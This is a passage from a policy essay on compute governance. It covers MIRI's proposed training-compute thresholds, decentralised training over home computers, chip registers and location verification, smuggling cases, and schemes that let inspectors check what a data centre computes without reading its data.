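Gaming cards have far less memory, typically between 16 and 32 gigabytes. A card with 32 gigabytes can train a model with about 2 billion parameters. To use up 10²² FLOP, its owner would have to train the model on about twenty times as much text as the rule recommends, and would get a weaker model than 10²² FLOP normally produces. Moving data in and out of the computer's main memory gets around the memory limit but slows training.

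Limited memory is much less of an obstacle for a cluster of 16 H100s. Each has 80 gigabytes, for a total of 1,280, which is nearly enough for a 91-billion-parameter model, the size that suits a compute budget of 10²⁴ FLOP. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that the 16-unit threshold is insufficient by itself and recommends adding a memory threshold. This need not affect gaming computers, which have little of the relevant kind of memory.

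### Why the line would have to fall

For the pace at which training methods improve, Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues from 2024, according to which the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To go on catching the same models, inspectors would have to lower the cluster line just as fast. If the factor is r, a line of 16 H100-equivalents must fall after t years to

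16 / r^t.

At r = 3, the threshold falls to 5.3 after one year and 1.8 after two. MIRI published the draft a year ago, so if the threshold was right then, on this estimate it should now be between five and six.

A machine with the speed of s H100s falls under the threshold after ln(16/s) / ln(r) years. The value of r is uncertain. MIRI wrote that newer data suggested a "much faster" trend than threefold, but did not give a figure there. In the next table, only the threefold rate is a published estimate. The sixfold and sixtyfold rates are examples of what "much faster" could mean, and the 1.2-fold rate represents a world where a treaty has nearly stopped progress.

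| Yearly fall in compute needed | Until one H100 is over the line | Until a fast gaming card is over | Until an office laptop is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 15 years | 21 years | 53 years |
| 3 times | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | 8.8 years |
| 6 times | 1.5 years | 2.2 years | 5.4 years |
| 60 times | 0.7 years | 0.9 years | 2.4 years |

The laptop column counts a laptop as a thousandth of an H100, the rough figure given earlier. All the columns are calculated on the generous assumption that home computers get no faster, and without accounting for memory limits.

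The table also assumes that the first threshold was only just low enough, which may be too pessimistic. The largest models of 2025 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, judging by comparisons in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). That is about 500 times the threshold in MIRI's proposed ban. A run just under 10²⁴ FLOP would match those models after 5.7 years at r = 3, or 3.5 years at r = 6. If such models are still safe, as MIRI believes, negotiators would have several years before they needed to lower the threshold. They would have less time if less capable models are already dangerous.

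Efficiency gains at large companies may also be worth less at home, because some improvements show up only in very large runs. An average taken from leading models could therefore overstate how quickly a small cluster improves. But progress comes in jumps. According to Scher and colleagues, Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, with a 7.2-fold saving by itself. Another idea of that size would bring the line from 16 to about two at once, and inspectors might not hear of it until somebody had used it.

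For these reasons MIRI's draft restricts research as well as chips. It would ban work on training outside monitored facilities and on methods that make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train. The bans are meant to lower r. If they brought it from 3 to 1.2, a fast gaming card would cross the threshold in twenty-one years instead of three and a half. Without such bans, Scher and colleagues expect that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think trying would be morally undesirable. Privacy at home under their treaty therefore depends on how well the research bans work.

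### Pooling home computers over the internet

A single gaming card is slow, but there are many millions of them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) proposes that policymakers call training "distributed" when it takes place in several data centres and "decentralised" when it relies on contributions from a community. Both approaches make training harder to detect, but only decentralised training is likely to involve people's homes.

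The main obstacle is the connection between machines. As *Agora* (2026) explains, a model that does not fit into one chip's memory has to be divided among many chips, which then work in lockstep and constantly exchange results. Data centres make this possible with very fast links, identical chips and hardware that seldom fails, all of which homes lack. Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at around 60 megabits a second. If home machines had to exchange everything they had learned after every step, training a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek's V3, would take 5,000 years.

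Developers have greatly reduced the traffic between machines by letting them work alone for many steps before exchanging results, and by compressing what they send. These methods waste some of the computing. Epoch AI reports that going from one participant to eight has the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5. If that trend continued to 10,000 participants, a decentralised run would need six times as much compute as a data centre to produce an equally good model. The extra compute would be expensive, but it would not stop a determined group.

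*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest decentralised training run on record when it appeared in March 2026. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text, which took about 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. MIRI's draft would have required approval for the run, which used nearly half the banned amount of computation. The participants were not households, however. Each supplied eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are newer and faster than the H100, so each participant's hardware alone was at or near the threshold for a covered cluster.

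Experiments with weaker hardware are smaller. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a training run that volunteers completed on consumer hardware in 22 days. A server with eight older data-centre chips would have needed more than three months. The paper also mentions a public run in 2025 that reached 7.5 billion parameters. In *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026), researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model over the internet on 16 separate cards, each with 48 gigabytes of memory, which is more than a gaming card has. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (October 2026) is about pooling the idle chips of universities and other institutions. It still lists slow and unreliable networks, mixed hardware and incompatible software as unsolved problems, and these would be worse in homes.

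The growth of decentralised training is harder to predict. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest centralised ones. Compute for the decentralised runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to catch up before 2030, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. It does not expect network speed to be the obstacle.

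Home computers would not have to match the leading companies to matter for a treaty, because MIRI's ban begins at a much lower level. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins on home computers, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. A network of that speed would perform 10²⁴ operations in about five days. Real training would take longer, perhaps much longer, because it does not split into independent pieces as protein simulations do. But the comparison suggests that volunteers already own enough hardware to break MIRI's limit if they could make it work together.

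*Plan A*, a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040, gives the most reassuring estimate. According to Astral Codex Ten, it calculates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Nobody could secretly recruit that many. But if a frontier run takes about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the number of devices needed is proportional to the compute, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take only 0.01–0.02% of the world's several billion devices, which is still hundreds of thousands of machines.

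A project that needs hundreds of thousands of volunteers has to advertise for them, so the authorities could learn of it from its website without looking inside anyone's computer. This privacy protection weakens as training requires fewer machines. At r = 3, a project that needs 500,000 machines today would need about 6,000 in four years, few enough for a private group.

### Running a released model at home

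People can also use AI at home without training anything. Some developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone may download and run these open-weight models. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A model with 30 billion parameters fits into 15 gigabytes if each parameter takes 4 bits, so a good gaming card can hold it, though the same card could train a model with only about 2 billion. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) points out that millions of laptops and other devices already contain AI processors that sit idle most of the day, and that models small enough to run on them are now useful.

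Limits on training compute do not affect this use. A model performs about two FLOP per parameter for each token it writes, so a 30-billion-parameter model needs roughly 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to write a million words. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of MIRI's monitored threshold. Small changes to a model also fall below the thresholds. Further training the same model on ten million tokens of the user's own text takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The ban on post-training begins at 10²³ FLOP, which the fast gaming card would need more than nine years to perform.

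Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can feasibly stop people from using models whose weights are already public, so they would only prevent large modifications. This is tolerable as long as the published models are not very dangerous. If somebody published a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, a limit on training would come too late, and they write that controls on running models would "require more invasive measures". On a home computer, that would probably mean checking what files people keep or what programs they run. A supporter of privacy therefore has a reason to want strict rules for data centres early on, since preventing the release of a dangerous model is much less intrusive than searching for copies afterwards.

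*Plan A* takes a similar approach. Astral Codex Ten reports that it would stop companies in the United States and China from training new open-weight models after 2030 and would not try to find the old ones. The essay calls this a real loss of freedom but argues that it requires no surveillance, because the companies would have no new models to publish.

### Research bans, changes to consumer chips, and defences

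MIRI would keep homes out of the treaty by slowing research. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another page on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, estimates that only hundreds or a few thousand people have the skills to improve AI algorithms, though it says the number could be much higher. Restricting them would affect far fewer people than restricting everyone with a gaming computer, but it would burden each of them more heavily because it would limit what they may study and publish. The page also warns that AI systems may begin to do such research themselves and could then be copied and run on modest hardware, in which case a ban aimed at human experts would no longer be enough.

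*Plan A* would regulate the supply of consumer hardware. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, governments would step in only if production of phones and computers were on course to reach about twice today's level. At present growth rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s, or sooner if AI caused an economic boom. Governments could then cap total production and let manufacturers trade permits, or require manufacturers to redesign consumer chips so they are unsuitable for training AI. Owners would not need a licence, though they might pay more for a new laptop.

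This treats households mildly, but a trigger that counts only machines ignores reductions in the compute needed to train a model. If production never grew but the compute needed for a given model fell threefold a year, a model that takes 5–10% of the world's devices today would take about 1% or less after two years. *Plan A* also tries to slow progress in methods, but it proposes making all AI research public, so any saving in compute would soon be available to everyone. The trigger would make more sense if it depended on the number of home machines needed to train a dangerous model.

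Others would accept that capable AI will spread, and would prepare for it. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that attempts to keep AI in few hands get harder to enforce as training becomes cheaper, and that a society which relies on them is badly prepared when they fail. They prefer resilience, meaning measures that reduce harm no matter who has the AI. For example, companies can fix software flaws before attackers find them, and suppliers can screen orders for dangerous DNA. Such measures work equally well whether a criminal used a data centre or a home computer, and they don't require anyone to monitor home computers.

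Scher and colleagues think defences are worthwhile but insufficient. They suggest that biological weapons may be among the technologies that favour the attacker. Even where defenders eventually have the advantage, as they may in computer security, there could be a dangerous period in which AI can attack systems that nobody has yet repaired. A limit on training could give defenders more time. At r = 3, a threshold that starts at 16 H100s gives them about three and a half years before fast gaming cards cross it, or longer if the threshold was set with a margin.

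The remaining disagreement is about what the danger is. Defences such as DNA screening are designed to stop people who misuse AI. MIRI is mainly worried about a superintelligence that pursues its own goals and could cause harm in ways no defender has thought of. Someone who considers such a system unlikely, or decades away, has little reason to accept a limit that may one day apply to home computers, but someone who expects it within a few years may accept the limit and hope that the research ban makes home inspections unnecessary.

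## Tracking chips from the factory to the owner

Inspectors cannot enforce a threshold of 16 H100s unless they know who owns the chips. They can start a record for each chip at the few factories that make AI chips and track it until it is destroyed. Manufacturers and large buyers then do most of the paperwork. The records show who has each chip and where it is, but not what it is computing.

### From the memory factory to destruction

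MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, includes a detailed scheme for tracking chips. The treaty's technical body would do the tracking and receive reports from member governments. The draft leaves the details of factory monitoring to an annex, so the first two rows of the table show what the monitoring records would have to contain.

| Stage | What goes on record | Who holds the record | What it reveals about the buyer |
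|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and processor fabrication | Number of parts made | Manufacturer, technical body | Nothing |
| Packaging, testing, server assembly | An identifier for each finished chip | Manufacturer, technical body | Little, unless the server is built to order |
| Sale | Buyer, model, quantity | Seller, technical body | How fast the buyer is growing |
| Shipping | Route and custody, notified 14 days ahead | Sending and receiving governments, technical body | Where the buyer is building |
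| Installation | Location, type, quantity, identifiers, connections between chips | Buyer's government, technical body | Capacity and layout of the site |
| Resale | New owner and place, approved in advance | Governments, technical body | A change of plans, or a need for cash |
| Destruction | Certificate from a supervised procedure | Technical body | When the owner retires equipment |

The count starts with memory because AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers mount in stacks beside the processor. Inspectors can compare the number of stacks that entered a packaging plant with the number of chips that left it, much as drug inspectors do with precursor chemicals. If each chip takes five stacks, and a plant received a million stacks but reported only 180,000 chips, 100,000 stacks would be unaccounted for, enough for another 20,000 chips. Some will have gone into faulty chips,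 so inspectors also have to count the scrap. This check doesn't cover gaming cards, which generally use a different kind of memory.

Very few companies can make the parts. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. Probably only two or three plants can run the TSMC process used to make most AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, and inspectors would need access to that too. The draft would halt AI chip production at any plant where inspectors could not do their work.

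Some of these plants also make phone processors. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise AI chips by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, but they admit that it is hard to tell from the outside what a chip does. Inspectors would probably need to see the designs, which are among a chip company's most valuable secrets.

Factory monitoring has a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty let inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years and weigh, or sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. The chips for a covered cluster would fit in the boot of a car, so inspectors at the gate would catch less, and counting chips inside the factory matters more.

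Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would send the technical body a register of its covered clusters, then update it at least every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is, but someone with fewer than 1,000 chips might have to move them into a monitored building and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

Companies and states would both want to keep such a register secret from outsiders. Scher and colleagues point to the START I treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons in a classified side agreement. Governments could keep a chip register secret in the same way, but companies would still have to trust several governments with their plans.

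*Plan A*, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, would require the same groups (chip factories, their customers and the data centres that host the chips) to register with the government and accept inspections. Customers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would also have to post basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database, whereas only inspectors and governments would see MIRI's register. Astral Codex Ten guesses that such rules would raise chip prices by a few percent and move the industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of regulatory burden among American industries.

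### Chips already in use

Records that begin at the factory miss every chip sold before the treaty. Scher and colleagues argue that these chips matter even if new ones soon make up most of the world's computing power, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. AI chips typically last only a few years, so the problem would fade if nobody could replace them, but 16 H100s could complete a banned run in that time.

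Inspectors would start with mandatory declarations and then look for owners who had not made one. Nvidia, its competitors and the companies that build servers, such as Dell and Supermicro, have records of what they sold and to whom. Domestic authorities would see all of these records from the past few years. Spot checks on a sample could be enough for foreign inspectors, and would expose fewer customers. The records are most useful for the first sale and become less useful each time a chip is passed on to a new owner.

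How much else inspectors would need depends on the size of the cluster. For each size, the table gives Scher and colleagues' judgement and their deadline for registering the cluster. The power figures include only the chips, at 700 watts each.

| H100s in the cluster | How hard to find | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Day 1 |
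| 10,000 | Probably easy | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Uncertain | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | Challenging | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | Not attempted | 0.7 kilowatts | 32 years | Never |

Except for the very largest clusters, each deadline is close to the time that a cluster of that size needs for a banned training run, so an owner who began one on the first day would be nearly finished when the inspectors arrived. The deadlines are also judgements, since nobody has tested how long inspectors would take to find a thousand hidden chips.

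Satellites can identify the largest sites by their substations, transmission lines and heat. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants draw similar amounts of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter to check that it still makes aluminium. Sixteen H100s draw about as much power as an electric car charger, and Scher and colleagues rate power data as useful only for 10,000 chips or more.

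To find smaller clusters, inspectors have to rely on people. They would interview the technicians who install cooling systems, buy chips back from owners, watch the repair trade and the black market, and run sting operations in which officers pose as buyers or sellers. These methods intrude more on individuals than satellite photographs do, and finding a small cluster achieves less than finding a large one. Whistleblowers help find clusters of every size. Scher and colleagues rate them as more useful to foreign inspectors than to domestic authorities, since foreigners have few other ways to learn of a project that a government is hiding. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026).

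### Customer checks in US export law

American export law already requires some of these records. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider sales to China of chips like Nvidia's H200 case by case, rather than presume it would refuse them. Its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, set out the conditions in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the seller claims. The application must describe the buyer's physical security, and the buyer must have "know your customer" procedures to check who its own customers are, so that no barred party can use the chips over the internet.

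The seller must also give the bureau a list of remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule's preamble sets no minimum amount of use, so the list may include small customers, but the bureau expects only about 100 more licence applications a year. Astral Codex Ten argues that these conditions already go a substantial part of the way to *Plan A*, and that hardly anyone noticed them. This is a fair reply to people who call any chip regulation dystopian, but the conditions apply only to exports to China and Macau, whereas *Plan A* would also register buyers at home.

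Some licence requirements depend on who owns the buyer. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes guidance issued on 31 May, under which a subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates. The exporter therefore has to trace the customer's owners as well as the shipment.

Until November, however, the rules covered only shipments, so a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a foreign data centre. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). A chip register would not have revealed this remote use, because the chips were where their owners said they were and only the users were elsewhere.

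On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close the gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will give companies based in China or other listed countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the same rating MIRI uses to define a cluster. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates the threshold with about 750 H100s, and adds that data centres must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. These checks require data centres to question many customers that are not Chinese-owned.

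A customer just under the threshold could still complete MIRI's banned run in about 15 days. The rule is meant to keep large amounts of computing away from particular countries, but a limit on everyone's training would need a much lower threshold. The rule also requires a licence for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would come close to a national register.

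### Checking where a chip is

A register goes out of date when somebody moves a chip without telling anyone. To check on a chip without a visit, inspectors can use a timing signal. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip's distance d from the server is at most

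d = c × t / 2,

where c is 300,000 kilometres a second. A reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 750 kilometres. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in China, which is about 2,000 kilometres away at the nearest large island. A slow connection or a deliberate delay can make the chip look farther away but never nearer. Several servers together narrow down the position.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says one advantage of this method is that it may reveal only a chip's general location. The method's main weakness, according to the report, is that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could have another machine answer in its place, so the chip needs strong protection against tampering. Existing chips may not be protected well enough to resist a determined state. Researchers have demonstrated timing checks on Nvidia's H100, according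 to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026).

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location check on advanced chips sold abroad. A House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). Its supporters now want to attach it to the annual defence bill. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (3 December 2026) quoted the head of an advocacy group who saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

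The bill allows facility inspections and company attestations as alternatives to timing signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text calls only for "periodic" audits, which would give a smuggler time to prepare unless the audits were random or at short notice. The objection seems right, though the Commerce Department could still choose random audits. The bill also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

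Whether the signals work at scale is still in dispute. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could do it. But at the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also found signals to be the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí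 puede rastrear* (2026).

Campaigners also disagree about privacy. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, claims that timing checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that location features could compromise the systems that the chips power. Both could be right, depending on the design. A signed reply need not reveal what the chip is being used for, and locating a chip to within 750 kilometres does not identify the building it is in. But the owner has to let the chip communicate with an outside server, and any flaw in the communication software would be present in every data centre that runs it.

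### What smuggling shows about tracking

In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. At the price MIRI gives for H100s in 2025, that sum would buy about 80,000 of them, enough for 5,000 clusters at the 16-chip threshold. The charges are allegations, and the real number of chips may be lower because newer chips cost more.

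Prosecutions give a minimum for the number of smuggled chips but little indication of the total. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. The tenfold range is a sign of how poor the records are. Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in the answer, says the diversion found by authorities and journalists is insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. Even if that is true, smuggled chips could still undermine a treaty, because 100,000 of them together could complete a banned run in three hours.

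The best-known case of suspected chip diversion involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). American prosecutors are investigating whether some of them went to China, which Megaspeed denies. The seller knew who bought the chips, but investigators have to establish where they went afterwards. The American government has reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments for this purpose.

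Better records alone would not have settled the matter. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four government agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but that the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not done so, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*.

In one respect, chips are harder to track under export controls than they would be under a treaty. China never agreed to the controls and has no reason to stop chips at its border, whereas a treaty member would have to declare its chips and admit inspectors. But a member that decided to cheat would be in much the same position as China is now, and could use smugglers who already know the trade. For new chips, a register that follows each one from the factory through resale should work much better than the present checks, which concentrate on the first sale. For chips that have already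 been smuggled, no seller's list names the present owner.

### When a register begins to record individuals

A register of clusters above 16 H100s contains companies, universities and government agencies, but very few private people, which is the main advantage for households of tracking chips over inspecting computers. Lowering the threshold to a single H100 would add more private people to the register. Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip and sale above one H100-equivalent but decided against it. They expect few such chips to remain unaccounted for once governments have listed all the clusters, and they rely on whistleblowers to report new clusters assembled from loose chips. Under their proposal, member states need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales.

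With a threshold of one H100-equivalent, the register would include small businesses, laboratories and hobbyists with an expensive workstation. It would exclude gamers for now, since a fast gaming card has about a third of an H100's speed. But if gaming cards doubled in speed every two and a half years, the fastest would overtake an H100 in about four years, and the register would begin to list their owners without any vote to lower the threshold.

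A rule that counted each buyer's total would cover gamers sooner. Three fast cards equal one H100, and a shop can't tell that a customer is buying a third card without a record of the first two. The government would therefore need a record of every sale, even to people who only ever buy one card. American pharmacies keep such records for cold medicine for the same reason.

MIRI's draft is also unclear about households. It requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval for "any planned transfer of AI chips", domestic or international, and its definition of AI chips includes graphics processors. Read literally, this covers a student who sells a used gaming card to a neighbour. Scher and colleagues can hardly intend this, because they reject a general register. Negotiators could fix it by setting a minimum size for the transfers that owners must report.

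Foster, the Chip Security Act's co-sponsor, plans a stricter bill for next year. Owners would need a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting, Infobae reports. The Chip Security Act requires location checks only for exported chips, but the new bill could also require a licence to operate a chip in an American home, depending on how it defines "advanced".

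The rules on destruction also affect households. Data centres replace their chips every few years, and private buyers could become able to afford the old ones. Under MIRI's draft, a worn-out or surplus AI chip counts as a working chip until the technical body certifies its destruction. Hobbyists and poorer universities would lose a source of cheap hardware, but fewer powerful chips would end up in homes, where inspectors could find them only by much more intrusive means.

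## Checking what a data centre runs without reading its data

An inspector may know from a register that a building holds 10,000 H100s, but as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out, a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering requests for recipes. Reading everything on the machines would show which it is doing, but it would also expose the company's model weights and code and the conversations of millions of users to an inspector who may work for a rival government. The inspector needs to find out whether restricted training took place while learning as little else as possible.

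Yonadav Shavit proposed an early method in the 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and companies would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would then examine a sample of chips to check whether the snapshots matched the records. Later proposals keep this outline but differ in who records the work and whose hardware checks it.

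### From network traffic to a verdict

A working draft from MIRI by Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a full scheme, which nobody has yet built. Cankaya assumes the worst about both sides. The operator of the data centre is a government working with all its companies, and it wants to use AI in secret. The inspector works for another government, which would like to steal the operator's models. Neither side trusts a chip that the other has made. The scheme has six steps:

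1. The two sides enclose a group of AI servers so that data can pass in and out only through a few optical fibres. A glass splitter on each fibre sends a copy of the traffic to a recording device, the network tap.
2. The tap divides the traffic into pieces and calculates a hash of each piece, which is a short number that serves as its fingerprint. Anyone who hashes the same data gets the same number, but nobody can feasibly recover the data from the hash or find different data that produce it.
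3. The hashes leave the building, and both sides store them. The traffic itself stays inside. The operator keeps it, together with a list of claims about it, for instance that certain hashes cover an answer to a customer.
4. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must feed the matching data into a small, isolated group of computers in the same building.
5. These computers hash the data again to confirm that the operator has not replaced them. Then they repeat the work. If the operator claims that a certain model answered a question, they give that model the same question and compare the answers. They also check that the model is an approved one.
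6. If the computers agree, a result leaves the building. When nothing is wrong, it contains only the hashes that passed.

Cryptographers call the third step a commitment. Once the inspector holds the hashes, the operator cannot substitute a false record to hide a violation, because its hashes would be different.

The tap receives everything the operator wants to hide, so Cankaya keeps it simple, with fixed circuits and no software. Another splitter gives the operator a copy of whatever the tap sends out, and the operator recalculates the hashes to check that the tap sent nothing else. The tap does not timestamp the hashes, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message. Instead, both sides record when each hash arrives.

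The computers that repeat the work are harder to make trustworthy. According to Cankaya, arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states would both trust, and have succeeded only with very simple circuits. A manufacturer can sabotage a chip without changing its visible layout by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon. Cankaya therefore wants at least three sets of computers from different suppliers in the audit room: the operator's, the inspector's and a third party's. Each repeats the work separately. The heavy calculations can run on ordinary AI chips, as long as a simpler computer compares their results with the operator's claimed answer and keeps that answer from the chips, so that a sabotaged chip cannot use it to fake a match.

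Repeating the work exactly is hard because AI chips round their results, and the order of the steps affects the rounding. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits gets 1,000 if it adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, since each 4 disappears in the rounding. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,010. A model performs billions of such additions, so a rerun in a different order may produce a different word. To repeat the order, the audit room needs a record of the type of chip, the software versions, how the operator divided the model among its chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment during inference, so Cankaya expects the extra records to add little overhead.

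A rerun may fail to match because the operator lied or because a cosmic ray flipped a bit. The agreement will soon collapse if the inspector treats every fault as a violation, but if the inspector excuses every fault, the operator can pass off cheating as an accident. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of investigations, each disclosing more than the last, that ends with a finding of error or malice. The two sides also need to agree on how many faults they will tolerate, because the inspector's computers could be programmed to disagree as a way of sending a one-bit signal out of the room.

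The scheme suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can serve customers as a self-contained group, and the questions and answers pass through the tap. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so the enclosure has to surround the whole cluster, or the taps have to handle the much faster connections inside it. But an inspector who only wants to rule out training can do so by confirming that inference accounts for everything the chips did.

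The audit could also take place off site. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre that the parties would build, guard and inspect together. The operator would supply its secrets and the inspector its secret tests, and neither could read what the other had sent. One shared building is easier to guard than an audit room in every data centre, but the operator's data have to travel to it. In Cankaya's main design, the data never leave the operator's site, even in encrypted form.

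Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data centre computing today, but that about five years of serious effort would make it possible. They base this on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that companies will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

### How many pieces to check

Re-running everything would take at least as much computing as the original work, so inspectors check a sample. The table applies the formula from the first section, 1 − (1 − f)^n, to larger samples. Here f is the illicit fraction of the work and n is the number of random checks.

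| Pieces checked | 1% of work illicit | 0.1% illicit | 0.01% illicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

For a 95% chance, the inspectors need about 3/f checks, whatever the size of the data centre.

Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100s hides one run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which MIRI's ban begins, in a year of lawful work. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the chips perform about 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations in the year, so the hidden run is 0.03% of the total. Inspectors need about 9,500 checks over the year, or 26 a day, for a 95% chance of catching it. Spreading the run over many months would not make it harder to catch, because only its share of the year's work matters. On a site with 1,000 H100s, the same run would be 3% of the year's work, and about 95 checks would be enough.

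The calculation holds only if the inspectors choose the pieces after the operator has committed to them, every piece represents the same amount of computing, a check always detects illicit work, and the records cover everything the chips did. If a check detects illicit work only half the time, the inspectors need twice as many checks. Gaps in the records are more serious, because extra checks cannot find work that the records omit.

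Inspectors therefore also have to compare the recorded work with what the chips could have done. Suppose meters show 10,000 H100s running at full power all week, but the records account for only 80% of their time. The missing 20% is equivalent to 2,000 chips, which could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in six days. Inspectors can also fill a machine's memory with random data and then ask for parts of it at unpredictable moments, though Cankaya treats this check as optional. If the machine returns them fast enough, it has no spare memory for a half-trained model. Filling the main memory takes tens of minutes and filling the disks takes hours, during which the machine can do little else.

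More checks also mean more false alarms. If one rerun in a thousand fails by accident, 9,500 checks a year produce nine or ten failures that somebody has to explain.

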